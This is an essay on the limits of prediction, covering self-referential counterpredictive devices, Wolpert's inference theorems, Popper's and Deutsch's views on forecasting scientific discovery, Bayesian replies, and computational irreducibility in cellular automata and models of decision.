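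For any program F that reads a description of a box and forecasts whether its blue or red lamp will light, one can build a box that contains F, runs it on the box's own description, and lights the other lamp. The box computes the forecast itself, so nobody has to tell it what F predicts. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) gives a recipe for doing this in the laboratory. For any deterministic predictor that always answers within a stated time, the recipe produces an experiment that runs the predictor on a description of the experiment itself and flips the first digit of its answer. If P is the first digit of the forecast and X is the first digit the experiment records, then X = 1 − P, so the forecast is wrong.

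Takács reports that Gijsbers concludes it makes no difference whether the predictor is physical or whether it reveals anything. If the universe can run a demon's forecasting method, a box in that universe can use the same method to make the demon's forecasts fail.

This is right, but it proves something different from the version with buttons. Compare:

- For every forecasting method, there is a box that it gets wrong.
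- There is a box that every forecasting method gets wrong.

Gijsbers's argument establishes only the first. A second program, G, can always correctly forecast the box that contains F by running F and reversing the answer. But somebody can then build a box that contains G, and G will be wrong about that one. In the button case, every predictor that has to press a button is wrong about the same box, whatever its method, but a predictor that doesn't press one can be right about it.

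Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, accepts that Gijsbers's example is technically correct. He denies that undecidability explains every case of the paradox, because the case with the buttons is fully decidable. The predictor's calculation finishes with the right answer, but the predictor can't reveal it. He also finds Gijsbers's example too artificial to tell us much about people, because they rarely have a copy of the program used to predict them.

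Takács agrees with Gijsbers and thinks the problem stems from self-prediction, a case that she says Rummens and Cuypers overlooked. She borrows a scenario from Donald MacKay, who argued in the 1960s that even a brain as mechanical as clockwork could not accept a complete forecast of itself without invalidating it. In her version, a computer calculates Peter's future decisions from a full description of his brain. The laws L and the description S imply that he will make decision P, and he reads this on the monitor. Reading it changes his brain, so S is out of date. The new description S′ includes his knowledge of the forecast, and L and S′ may imply a different decision, P′. If he then reads P′ on the monitor, his brain changes again.

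Peter might also read that he is going to have coffee, agree that it's a good idea, and have coffee. Reading the forecast would change his brain but not his decision. For the forecast to fail, what Peter learns must change the thing forecast, and Takács's scenario shows only that this can happen. Her claim that he has no guarantee is better supported, because he may choose to defy whatever the monitor shows.

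### Two computers asked about each other

David Wolpert's *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems* proves that no physical computer can correctly predict the future of every system outside itself before that future arrives. This limit applies even to systems the computer doesn't interact with. Two computers that have no contact with each other illustrate the core idea. Each has to print "yes" or "no" by noon.

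- Ask the first computer: will the second one print "yes"?
- Ask the second computer: will the first one print "no"?

If the first computer is right, the two answers are the same, and if the second is right, they are different, so the computers can't both be right. This is a version of the liar paradox with two computers, but it involves no lying, and neither question refers to itself.

Wolpert's theorem holds for computers that are infinitely fast or more powerful than anything Turing described, and for "computers" that include human beings. It holds even if somebody gives the machine the correct answer at the start. Because time plays no role in the proof, the same limit applies to working out the past, and to observing and controlling things. The theorem also applies to finite systems, whereas halting-problem arguments usually need a machine with unlimited memory or running time.

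It needs one assumption, that the universe could contain a second computer as powerful as the first. Wolpert considers this assumption safe for anything people will ever build. *Physical limits of inference* (2007) shows that without it, at most one device in a universe could predict all the others with guaranteed accuracy, provided that people can choose each device's question independently of the questions they ask the others. Wolpert called this, half in jest, a "monotheism theorem". *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that such a device still couldn't reliably predict itself, even in a weak sense of prediction.

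In the example with two computers, exactly one of them is wrong, but the theorem doesn't establish which one, or how often a good computer will be wrong. A good computer might fail only on questions that somebody has deliberately crossed in this way, and be right about every comet, election and chemist. So Wolpert's theorem rules out an infallible predictor of everything, but not a reliable predictor of science.

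### Determinism survives

Popper argued in 1950 that no physical machine could predict everything, even in a Newtonian world. He thought this showed more than a limit on prediction, and he based his indeterminism about classical physics partly on it. *Popper on Determinism* (1995) calls determinism a central theme of his thought and reports that he considered his case against it crucial to defending human freedom, creativity and the rationality of science.

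Indeterminism follows if determinism is defined as predictability from inside, as Popper defined it, but not if determinism has its ordinary sense. The story of the two-lamp box assumes a deterministic world, where at every moment the laws and the present state fix both which button the predictor will press and which lamp will light. Popper was aware of the difference. The biologist John Maynard Smith, in his 1983 review of *The Open Universe*, notes that Popper didn't think anyone could ultimately refute the purely philosophical kind of determinism, on which the future already exists like the later frames of a film. Popper denied only that science gives us any reason to believe it.

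But if the past fixes the future, why can't a predictor that knows the past announce the future? Ismael (2019) gives a two-part answer in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*.

One obstacle to prediction is missing information. In Newton's physics, a list of past events fixes a future event only if the list is complete, because an unlisted object could change the forces. Someone inside the universe could collect facts for ever without being entitled to conclude that the list is complete. Under relativity, nobody on Earth can yet know about a solar flare that went off five minutes ago, because its light takes about eight minutes to reach us, but the flare may disturb a radio here three minutes from now. Ismael concludes that determinism does not imply that anyone inside the world could have enough information to predict everything.

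This explains why there are no perfect predictors, but the predictor would still get the lamp wrong if the box were shielded from solar flares. Ismael's other point explains why. The past affects which lamp lights only through the forecast itself. To calculate which lamp will light, the predictor needs to know which button it will press, but that is what it is trying to decide. If somebody else presses the buttons, the predictor can easily forecast the lamp.

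*Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) maintains that the paradox has no implications for determinism or for the predictability of deterministic systems. This seems correct for determinism, but whether it is correct for predictability depends on who is predicting. The paradox doesn't affect a predictor outside the system, but it is a problem for a government that has to publish its economic forecasts, because people can react to a forecast and change the outcome.

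*On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) makes a related criticism of Popper and Wolpert, who both require the predictor to be part of the world it predicts. That requirement is informative about predicting the world as a whole, but it makes their definitions poorly suited to asking whether a particular process is predictable, which is what we want to know about the growth of knowledge.

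### Self-predictions that come true

Many self-predictions succeed, and not only for the program that always prints 0. A railway company that publishes a timetable is predicting its own behaviour, and it is often right. Ismael points out that some questions about oneself are impossible to get wrong. If a computer is asked to display the word it is about to display, any word it displays is correct. She thinks decisions are like this. When you ask yourself what you will decide, any decision you reach is the right answer, although other people may find the same question very hard.

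An announced forecast only needs a response that leaves it true. With two lamps, a box can respond to the announcement in four ways:

| What the box does | Announcements that come true |
|---|---|
| Always lights blue | Blue |
| Always lights red | Red |
| Lights the announced colour | Blue or red |
| Lights the other colour | None |

Only the last of these defeats the predictor. Rummens and Cuypers treat the obedient box in the third row as an exception and say that situations of this kind will generally have no solution. That seems too pessimistic. If there are n possible outcomes and we choose a response to each announcement at random, the chance that no announcement comes true is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ. This is 25 per cent for two outcomes and never rises above about 37 per cent. Real people don't respond at random, but there is no general reason to expect that their responses will make every announcement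 false.

Forecasts of quantities are often safer still. Ismael mentions that publishing election forecasts affects who turns out to vote. In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon showed that a correct public forecast can still exist, as long as small changes in the forecast produce only small changes in the result. Suppose some voters like to support the underdog, so that a candidate whose announced share is x actually gets 0.6 − 0.2x. If the pollster announces 60 per cent, she gets 48 per cent, but if the pollster announces 50 per cent, she gets exactly 50. Making the correct forecast requires knowing how the voters will respond, which is difficult but logically possible.

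No such compromise is possible with the lamps, because a box can't light half blue. The closest alternative is to forecast a probability. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a machine that queries an oracle about whether the machine's own chance of printing 1 is above one half. It then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Neither definite answer is consistent, so the oracle must answer at random, in such a way that the machine prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half. The forecast "50 per cent" is then correct, but it doesn't help anyone predict which digit the machine will print.

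### Lamps and discoveries

This argument has little to do with knowledge. The box with two lamps discovers nothing, yet a predictor that must press a button finds it as unpredictable as any scientist. Scientists also mostly don't behave like the box. If somebody had shown Einstein the field equations of general relativity in 1901, he wouldn't have written down different ones just to contradict the forecast. He might have needed some years to learn the mathematics, but he would presumably have agreed with them in the end. Revealing the forecast would have made it wrong about the date and the discoverer, but not about the theory.

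So (B) supports Popper's attack on historicism less than he hoped. He needed to show that no scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, but (B) shows only that no method can be guaranteed to predict all of a society's own results. Programmers routinely prove that particular programs will stop, despite Turing's theorem. A society might likewise have a method that predicts many of its own results and fails on a few. If it can't predict the content of its next great theory, that is because of argument (A).

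Even the limited result does not apply to a predictor outside the society. The astronomer with the telescope never announces anything, and no physicist on Earth runs a copy of her program. If she has enough data and computing power, nothing in (B) prevents her from working out what a particular physicist will write next year. She can also work out which lamp will light at noon.

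## Deutsch's version and the dispute over probability

Deutsch's version of the claim, in the chapter "Optimism" of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), doesn't depend on self-prediction. He starts from the idea that theories predict things by explaining them. Newton's theory of gravity explains why comets move as they do, so it also works for comets that nobody had seen in Newton's lifetime. Deutsch calls this the theory's reach. He argues that no theory has enough reach to predict what will replace it, or what effects the replacement will have.

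This rests on argument (A). In Joe Walker's interview *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch imagines someone in 1900 trying to forecast how people will produce energy. Radioactivity was a recent discovery, and nobody knew it could be a source of power. Anyone who predicted nuclear power in 1900 would therefore already have had the idea.

Deutsch adds that even knowing about one discovery in advance wouldn't have helped much. A forecaster who somehow knew that nuclear power was coming might have concluded that people would burn far less coal and oil after 1950, so carbon dioxide wouldn't build up in the atmosphere. But he couldn't have known about the environmental movement that later turned many people against nuclear power. One can argue about how much that movement mattered, but it seems right that what people do with one new idea depends on other new ideas.

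### Prediction and prophecy

According to Deutsch, a prediction differs from a prophecy in that it follows from a good explanation. A good explanation, in his sense, is hard to vary, meaning you can't easily change its details and still account for the same facts.

Predictions can fail too. Even astronomers' forecasts of Mars's orbit could turn out wrong, because people might one day decide to move the planet. Deutsch still counts these forecasts as predictions, because human life would have to change enormously before anyone could do that. He treats forecasts of the Earth's atmosphere differently because, according to our best explanations, people are already changing it. So he sorts forecasts by how much new knowledge might interfere with them, although he admits that nobody can be certain of this either.

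Deutsch has applied the distinction to his own writing. Walker pointed out that *The Beginning of Infinity* seems to say that people will achieve immortality within a few lifetimes. Deutsch couldn't remember his wording, but he said that if he had written that people would solve the problem within some number of years, it was a prophecy and a mistake. He defended only the claim that nothing in present biology implies that ageing must kill us.

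Deutsch was more generous to an old book that predicted the Soviet Union would not survive until 1984. He admired it for explaining why the system couldn't last, and considered it only five years out. The case is difficult for him because what happened to the Soviet Union depended on ideas that its rulers and citizens had not yet had when the book came out. Perhaps the explanation held for almost any ideas they might have had. If so, we can sometimes use a good explanation to predict the outcome of a process that new ideas affect.

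### Minds as programs

Popper connected the openness of the future with indeterminism, but Deutsch doesn't. He accepts Hugh Everett's version of quantum theory, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in a different universe. He explained in Naval's 2023 interview *David Deutsch* that the equations in this version hold everywhere, even when somebody makes an observation. The laws then fix what happens in all the universes taken together, though a person in one of them still can't tell which outcome she will see. Deutsch told Walker that he and the physicist Bryce DeWitt once visited Popper to explain that Popper had misunderstood quantum theory. Popper listened carefully and said he would have to change a forthcoming book, but he published it with his old view in it.

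Deutsch sometimes sounds like an indeterminist when he is making a point about prediction that a determinist can accept. In Carroll's *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, Deutsch calls the origin of life and the Enlightenment "indeterministic things" to contrast them with changes such as freezing, whose timing we can predict from a theory.

Deutsch also has a theory about computers that Popper's argument did not use. In 1936 Alan Turing described a machine that can carry out any computation that any other machine of its kind can. In 1985 Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can simulate every physical process. Nielsen, in *Interesting problems*, calls this the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle and says that most educated people believe it, whether or not they realise it. Nobody has proved it, and while Nielsen thought it held for Newton's physics, he described the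 question as open for general relativity and the standard model of particle physics.

If the principle is true, it applies to brains. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that only speed and memory limit which programs a brain can run, and that we can add more of both. He concedes that nobody can prove that simulating a brain is possible without either doing it or producing a design that demonstrably works. But he thinks "it's impossible" is a bad explanation unless someone can say why. (Simulating the whole universe is a different matter. No computer inside the universe would have enough memory, partly because it would have to simulate itself.)

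From here it is a short way to the claim that predicting a discovery means making it:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, given enough memory and time.
2. A thinking brain is a physical process, so a universal computer can simulate it.
3. If a program's output contains knowledge that nobody put into the program, the program created that knowledge.
4. So a computer that simulates someone making a discovery creates the knowledge itself.

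Step 3 comes from the book's chapter on artificial intelligence, where Deutsch discusses Elbot, a chatbot that won a prize in 2008. When a judge typed "spose", meaning "suppose", Elbot replied with a joke about robots' marriages, presumably because the program had matched the word to "spouse". If a programmer had stored the joke, the programmer created it, but if no such joke had ever been in the program, the program created it and we would have to think quite differently about Elbot. The words on the screen would be the same in both cases, so we need an explanation of where they came from.

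Suppose that in 1993 a very fast computer simulates Andrew Wiles and his surroundings, and prints the proof of Fermat's last theorem a year before Wiles finishes it. By Deutsch's test, the program created the proof, because nobody gave it to the computer.

Readers infer step 4 from Deutsch's premises, but he doesn't draw that conclusion in the chapter or in these interviews. He comes closest when he tells Patel that a simulation of human evolution would contain real people who really suffer, and that running it would be the greatest crime in history. He also told the economist Tyler Cowen that he is nothing but a program running in his brain, so if the program ran somewhere else instead, he would have travelled there. Someone who thinks simulated people are real people would presumably also think that their discoveries are real.

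The four steps show only that simulation is one way to predict a discovery. Argument (C) requires it to be the only way, which formal work on simulation has tried to establish.

### Six chambers and one bullet

Popper's argument would support almost everything Deutsch has claimed up to this point. Popper's five steps don't cover probabilities, but Deutsch says that no good explanation can give us even the *probability* of an outcome if the creation of new knowledge will significantly affect it.

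Deutsch argues against the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave civilisation a 50 per cent chance of surviving the century. Rees compared our situation to Russian roulette. Someone who plays with one bullet in six chambers, spinning the cylinder each time, survives n rounds with probability (5/6)ⁿ, which falls below one half at n = 4. Similarly, the total risk from new technologies can be high even if no single one is very dangerous, because each adds a risk and we need to be unlucky only once. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord more recently put the chance that we don't get through the next hundred years at about 1 in 6.

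Deutsch replies that nothing a roulette player thinks can change the odds, whereas the future of civilisation depends entirely on what people think and do. That dependence can't be enough to rule out a probability, because a driver's chance of crashing also depends on what she thinks and does, and insurers still estimate it.

Deutsch also has a better reply, which is that in roulette we know all the possible outcomes and the chance of each, but for civilisation we can't even list the outcomes, because some depend on ideas that nobody has had. People in 1900 didn't consider the internet unlikely, since they had never thought of it. But Rees could answer that his list has only two outcomes, "civilisation survives the century" and "it doesn't", and that one of them will happen whatever people invent.

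So Deutsch needs to say what is wrong with putting a number on one of the two. In the interview with Walker, he says that frequencies give us probabilities only when we have a good explanation of the physical process behind them. Asked whether estimates like Ord's should help us decide which risks to tackle, he answers "Basically, absolutely not", but he makes an exception for asteroids from the asteroid belt. His book says that a kilometre-wide asteroid strikes the Earth about once in 250,000 years, which makes the chance in any one century about 1 in 2,500. That number follows from our knowledge of why asteroids move as they do.

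The exception is a little awkward, because Deutsch also says that we now know how to defend ourselves against such asteroids. The figure of 1 in 2,500 is the chance of an impact if nobody does anything. Ord's figure is supposed to account for how people will respond to the dangers, and we have no comparable theory of that. I think this is a reason to trust Ord's number much less than the asteroid number, but not to dismiss it as meaningless.

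Deutsch himself sometimes reasons as Rees does. At the end of the chapter, in a passage also published as *The Principle of Optimism*, he tells of a prisoner who escapes execution by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. The king might die, the horse might die, or the prisoner might think of some trick. Deutsch comments that each possibility may be unlikely, but only one of them has to happen. If there were 20 independent ways out, each with a 5 per cent chance, the prisoner would escape with probability

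1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Twenty independent dangers, each with a 5 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, would together destroy it with the same probability. If the arithmetic is illegitimate for Rees because nobody knows the numbers, it can't do much to support the prisoner's reasoning either.

### The sixth place of decimals

Deutsch's main example of prophecy is a speech the physicist Albert Michelson gave in 1894 at the opening of a laboratory in Chicago. Michelson said that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws, and that the possibility of new discoveries ever replacing them was "exceedingly remote". He said future discoveries would be in "the sixth place of decimals". Within about thirty years, relativity and quantum theory had replaced the foundations of that physics.

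Michelson had even helped to bring this about. In 1887 he and Edward Morley had found, without realising it, that the speed of light is the same for observers moving differently, which later became central to special relativity. Deutsch says that when an experiment gives an odd result, we can't tell in advance whether the explanation will be a small correction or a revolution. The history of astronomy supports him, since a new planet explained the oddities in Uranus's orbit, but only a new theory of gravity explained those in Mercury's. More recently, some physicists thought they had seen neutrinos travelling faster than light, but the cause was a faulty connector.

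According to Deutsch, Michelson went wrong because he used the physics of 1894 to judge what might replace it. The expansion of the universe never occurred to him, so he did not judge it improbable.

That explains why Michelson couldn't have predicted the *content* of the new physics, but his claim was about whether there would be any new foundations at all. That is an occurrence prediction, and he got it wrong. A colleague with no idea of relativity could have said in 1894 that physicists would probably revise some fundamental law within fifty years, and she would have been right. She could have pointed out that people had been just as confident a century earlier, when Joseph-Louis Lagrange called Newton the luckiest of geniuses because the system of the world can be discovered only once. Michelson's speech is good evidence that experts can be badly overconfident about the future of their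 subject, but it doesn't show that every estimate would have been as bad as his.

### Expecting better than you expect

Deutsch thinks prophecy is biased towards pessimism. We can often foresee a problem using what we know now, but we can't foresee solutions that nobody has thought of, so the future looks worse than it will be. His example is Malthus, who was wrong about the food supply but not about population, because the food supply depended more on new knowledge.

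*David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a talk he gave in Oxford, raises an obvious objection. If the future is unknowable, how can anyone know that forecasts of it err in a particular direction? Many people on LessWrong are Bayesians, who express their beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. A Bayesian can make the objection sharper. Let X measure how well things turn out, and let m be my expectation of X. Then

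E(X − m) = E(X) − m = 0,

so I can't consistently expect things to go better than I expect. If I believe that my forecast is too gloomy, I should raise it until I no longer know which way it errs.

The equation is correct, but it applies to my final forecast, whereas Deutsch is criticising a method of forecasting that leaves out future solutions. Such a method can give forecasts that are too gloomy by an unknown amount, just as bathroom scales can read too low. Someone who knows her scales read too low, but not by how much, knows only that she weighs more than the reading, and she would stop giving the reading as her weight. So the Bayesians are right that anyone who accepts Deutsch's argument should become more hopeful, and Deutsch is right that the argument doesn't determine how much more.

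It's less clear that the bias is always towards pessimism. New knowledge brings dangers as well as solutions, and in 1900 nuclear weapons were as hard to foresee as nuclear power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black one, a technology that destroys whoever invents it. Deutsch answers that each white ball we draw reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge in general makes us better at surviving. But he told Patel that this isn't a law of nature, and that the next ball could be black. When Naval raised the complaint that optimists can't name the discoveries they are counting on, Deutsch replied that he doesn't claim the knowledge will be created, since people might make bad choices or overlook an obvious solution.

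Deutsch's optimism is therefore much less of a forecast than it sounds. In Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he describes it as the view that all evils come from a lack of knowledge, and that reason and science can supply that knowledge. This view could be true even if humanity is extinct in fifty years.

### A probability for "something else"

Deutsch has no quarrel with Bayes' theorem, which says how evidence E should change the probability of a hypothesis H:

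P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)]

Deutsch objects to using Bayes' theorem as a general theory of knowledge. If H is "the next card is an ace", not-H is a definite list of cards. If H is Newton's theory of gravity, not-H includes every other theory of gravity, most of which nobody has thought of. To apply the theorem to the odd motion of Mercury in 1900, a physicist would have needed to know how probable that motion was if not-H were true. But not-H included general relativity, which nobody had thought of yet. A comment quoted under the title *The Worldview of David Deutsch* concedes some truth in this. In practice, a Bayesian can name a few rivals to H but can't specify all of them.

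Bayesians reply that you can still assign some probability to what you haven't thought of. A forecaster in 1900 might have said that in a hundred years the world's main new source of energy would be oil (60 per cent), water and wind (30 per cent), or something nobody has thought of yet (10 per cent). These probabilities add up to 100 per cent, and the forecaster could give the last one without having any idea of nuclear power.

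This reply works for occurrence predictions. Argument (A) rules out stating an idea before anyone has it, and saying "something else" doesn't state one. Deutsch is right about content predictions, and his claim about probabilities adds to Popper's. To give a particular new theory a 3 per cent chance, you have to say which theory you mean, so a complete list of future theories with their odds would be as impossible as a single correct content prediction.

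Many forecasts that people care about fall in between, because they are about the *effects* of discoveries. We can't tell from the 10 per cent for "something else" whether carbon dioxide will build up in the atmosphere. That depends on whether the unknown source produces any, which is a question about its content. The forecaster could put a probability on that as well, but he would have very little to base it on, and it would be hard to say what evidence should change his mind.

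The LessWrong post uses chess as an analogy. You can't predict a much better player's moves, because if you could, you could play as well yourself, but you can predict that the better player will win. The analogy illustrates well that you can predict an outcome without knowing the content, but it is a weaker guide to how reliable such predictions are. In chess we know every possible result and have seen strong players beat weak ones many times, but we have not observed many civilisations going through the twenty-first century.

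Deutsch does allow *expectations* about discoveries. In a 1962 speech defending the plan to go to the moon, President Kennedy said the rocket would need alloys that nobody had invented yet. Deutsch says that people could rationally expect the project to succeed, but that nobody could have given a probability of success until it was far advanced, because success depended on unknown solutions to unknown problems. He also warns against confusing a hard problem with one that people are unlikely to solve, since difficulty often attracts people to a problem.

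I doubt that expectation and probability are so separate. Suppose someone in 1962 expects the landing to succeed, and a friend offers her an even bet on either outcome. If she would rather bet on success, she is treating it as more likely than not. That is a probability, though a vague one, and Deutsch would be right to object if she called it 73 per cent.

### Wiles's last look

Some of Deutsch's readers think Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem shows that estimating the chance of a discovery is hopeless. Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it turned out to have a gap. On the morning of 19 September 1994, he was close to giving up. He took a final look at his method to understand why it couldn't work, and suddenly saw how to repair the proof. Nobody was in a better position to judge his chances that morning, and he would have put them very low. These readers say this is because we can't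 measure how far we are from a solution until we know what it is.

There are several good replies. A single unlikely event doesn't show that the estimate was bad. If you give a hundred events a 5 per cent chance each, about five should happen. Wiles was also deciding whether to go on, rather than trying to make an accurate estimate, and he can't have thought it completely pointless, because he did take one more look. Finally, we remember that morning because he succeeded. He had been trying to fill the gap for about a year, and "probably not today" would have been correct on every earlier morning.

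Another reply uses a bet. Suppose someone offers you odds of 100 to 1 on a commercially viable fusion plant operating by 2030, or the same odds against it, and you can take only one side. If you knew nothing about future discoveries, you wouldn't care which side you got. Almost everyone would care. A defender of the Wiles argument can say that this preference reflects only a feeling, which is no evidence about the discoveries fusion still needs. But we can check whether such feelings tend to be right by recording many of them and waiting for the outcomes. Walker asked Deutsch whether he knew Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, and Deutsch said he didn't.

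The example of Wiles does show that even the leading expert may be unable to say when a particular breakthrough will come. It concerns only the breakthrough's occurrence, since everybody already knew what the theorem said and what a proof of it would achieve. Nobody could have written down the content of the missing step on the evening of 18 September without completing the proof a day early.

Deutsch's own view of computers suggests one way to get a defensible probability for a discovery. If outside predictors simulated Wiles a thousand times from the summer of 1993, with tiny differences at the start, and he repaired the proof by the end of 1994 in 640 of the runs, they could say that his chance had been about 64 per cent. They would have a good explanation of the process behind that number, but they would also already have the proof, because each of the 640 successful runs would contain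 a copy.

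## Why an outside predictor may have to run the process

According to argument (C), an outside predictor must simulate Wiles at least once to forecast his proof, because its model can't leave out the thinking that produces the proof.

Much of the support for (C) comes from an idea in computer science. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its later states substantially faster than by going through its steps. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) says figuratively that such a process has no formula that gives step n directly. Wolfram conjectured that in most cases no such formula exists.

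### A row with 128 black cells

Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind starts with a row of black and white cells, and a fixed rule determines the colour of each cell in the next row from the colours of the three nearest cells above it. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, which Wolfram numbered.

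In Rule 90, a new cell is black if exactly one of the two cells diagonally above it is black. Starting from a single black cell, this rule draws Pascal's triangle with odd numbers in black and even numbers in white. This is because each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, so it is odd exactly when one of those is odd and the other is even. For example, row 4 of the triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, and row 4 of the automaton is black only at its two ends.

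The numbers in row n of the triangle are the binomial coefficients C(n, k), with k counting from 0 at the left. (In the automaton they take up every other cell, and the cells in between are white.) There is a quick test for whether C(n, k) is odd. Write n and k in binary, and check that n has a 1 everywhere that k has a 1. For row 1,000,000,

n = 11110100001001000000.

For example, k = 64 is 1000000 in binary. Its only 1 is in the seventh place from the right, where n also has a 1, so the cell is black. But k = 65 has another 1 in the last place, where n has a 0, so that cell is white. Checking any cell in the row takes about 20 comparisons of digits, whereas running the rule to reach that row takes about a trillion cell updates. The test also gives the number of black cells in the row. Since n has seven 1s, and k can have a 1 or a 0 in each of those places, 2⁷ = 128 of the 2,000,001 cells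 are black.

### Rule 30

Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A new cell is black if the cell to its upper left is black, or if at least one of the other two cells above it is black, but not if both of these are true. From a single black cell, the rule produces a pattern whose centre column looks random. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, reports that 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in that column are black. He offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the column:

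- Does it ever start to repeat?
- Are black and white equally common in the long run?
- Does finding the nth cell always take an amount of work at least proportional to n?

Running the rule directly takes an amount of work proportional to n².

Parts of the pattern do have shortcuts. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) proves that the diagonals parallel to the right-hand edge repeat, with periods that are powers of two. The outermost diagonal is always black, and the next one alternates, with white in the even-numbered rows. So we know without running the rule that row 1,000,000 ends with a white cell followed by a black one.

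Known shortcuts for computing the centre column save only a modest amount of work. A program can compute in advance, for every possible block of 24 cells, what the middle eight cells will be eight steps later. This table has about 17 million entries, and each look-up replaces 64 cell updates, so reaching row 1,000,000 takes about 16 billion look-ups instead of a trillion updates. If the table grows with the row number n, the work falls from about n² to about n²/(log n)². Nobody seems to have found a substantially faster method.

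Nobody appears to have claimed the prizes in 2025 or 2026. In April 2026, MathWorld still listed the problems without a solution. *Rule 30 Resolved* (2026), posted in March, announces a resolution, but the result depends on added conditions about "stability" and a "spectral gap", so it doesn't answer Wolfram's questions as he asked them.

A process may have a shortcut that nobody has found yet. In October 2026, the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) described an AI system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge that studies small Turing machines, simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on a tape. For 11 machines that had no documented analysis, the system found rules that cover many steps at once and proved them correct in the proof checker Lean. These rules make it possible to follow the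 machines without working through every step, although we still don't know whether any of them ever stops.

### What counts as a shortcut

"No shortcut" is surprisingly hard to define. Suppose a program computes every row of Rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swaps them back at the end. It never goes through the automaton's actual states, but it clearly hasn't found a shortcut. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives a definition that allows for such cases. Let f(n) be the state of a process after n steps.

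1. An *enumerating* machine writes down f(1), f(2) and so on, on its way to f(n). Let T(n) be the time taken by the fastest machine of this kind.
2. A machine *approximates* an enumerating machine if, on its way to f(n), it writes down data from which a fixed program can recover each earlier state. The time for each recovery must be much shorter than T(n)/n, the average time per step.
3. The process is computationally irreducible if every machine that computes f(n) for all n approximates an enumerating machine.

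They prove that no machine can compute an irreducible process faster than the best enumerating machine, except by a constant factor. Any machine that computes the process can be made to recover and write down each state as it goes. That makes it an enumerating machine, so it takes at least T(n) steps. The recoveries add very little time. If T(n) is a million steps for n = 1,000, and each recovery takes 10 steps, they add only 1 per cent. So the original machine can't have been much faster than T(n).

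Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, points out that Wolfram's idea combines the claim that predicting a process takes as long as running it with the claim that the predictor must pass through the same states. The first could be true without the second. For example, according to Wolfram, people assumed until the 1990s that finding the nth digit of π required computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a way to skip them, but the work still grows at least in proportion to n.

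Zwirn and Delahaye left open the problem of proving that any particular process meets their definition of irreducibility. Their candidates include Rule 30, the factorials and the prime numbers. Irreducibility is much more of a conjecture for a brain than for Rule 30, which can be stated in one sentence.

The definition also concerns methods that work for every n. For any single n, there is always a very fast program that just prints the answer. This matters for argument (C), because Einstein completed general relativity only once. Irreducibility could limit a general method for predicting what physicists will write, but it can't show that a correct prediction of this one event must have come from a replica.

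### Lloyd's deadline

Computer scientists can construct calculations that provably have no large shortcuts. In 2012, the physicist Seth Lloyd applied a proof of this kind to decisions. Krumm and Müller (2021) explain in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that Lloyd treats anyone who makes a decision as a Turing machine that receives a question and answers yes or no. If these machines have no time limit, no program can predict them all, for the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. If every machine has a time limit, T, a program can predict them all, but it sometimes needs longer than T.

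The proof uses the same trick as Gijsbers's box. If a general method always finished well before the deadline, a decider could run that method on the decider's own description, give the opposite answer, and still meet the deadline.

Lloyd concluded that people feel free because, in general, they cannot know what they will decide without a process at least as involved as deciding. But his proof shows only that, for *some* deciders, any general method of prediction will fail to finish before they decide. A method could be too slow for deciders that act contrary to its predictions and still be fast enough to predict every mathematician who has ever lived.

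### The cook in the sealed apartment

Wolfram also strongly suspected that our brains carry out irreducible computations and that this makes our will seem free. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord objected that a will can seem free without being free. Krumm and Müller accept this objection and look for a property that doesn't depend on speed.

They imagine John Smith, a talented and emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. Some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. On others he remembers his travels in Vietnam and makes pho. One night, while John is shut in his apartment, a machine scans the apartment and everything in it, including his brain. The physics is deterministic, and a computer locked in a safe simulates the apartment until the simulated John makes breakfast.

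If the computer finishes before dawn, the experimenters can tell John what he is about to cook. If it finishes late, they can open the safe in front of him after he has eaten. In either case, they might say that his thoughts this morning had nothing to do with his choice, since the computer predicted the omelette from last night's data alone. Krumm and Müller reply that what matters is whether the computer also had to "think about John's late wife" in some sense, not when it finished. If it could predict the omelette by completely unrelated means, John has reason to worry. But if every successful simulation has to contain something that corresponds to those thoughts, then they were indispensable, and John can regard himself as the source of his choice.

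They call this property *computational sourcehood*. A process has it if reproducing its outputs typically requires representing its relevant inner steps, however long that takes. This is almost exactly what (C) requires, because a simulation that contains the relevant steps of a process is a replica.

To study the question mathematically, they treat John as a Turing machine, T, and the computer in the safe as a *universal* machine, U, which can do the work of any other. If U gets a description of T followed by an input x, it prints whatever T would print for x:

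U(p_T x) = T(x),

where p_T is the description of T. Krumm and Müller conjecture that, for a large class of machines T, every universal machine can do this on most inputs only by going through copies of T's successive states. The revised version of their paper, *Free agency and determinism* (2021, revised 2023), speaks of "a large class" of machines, where the original had "most".

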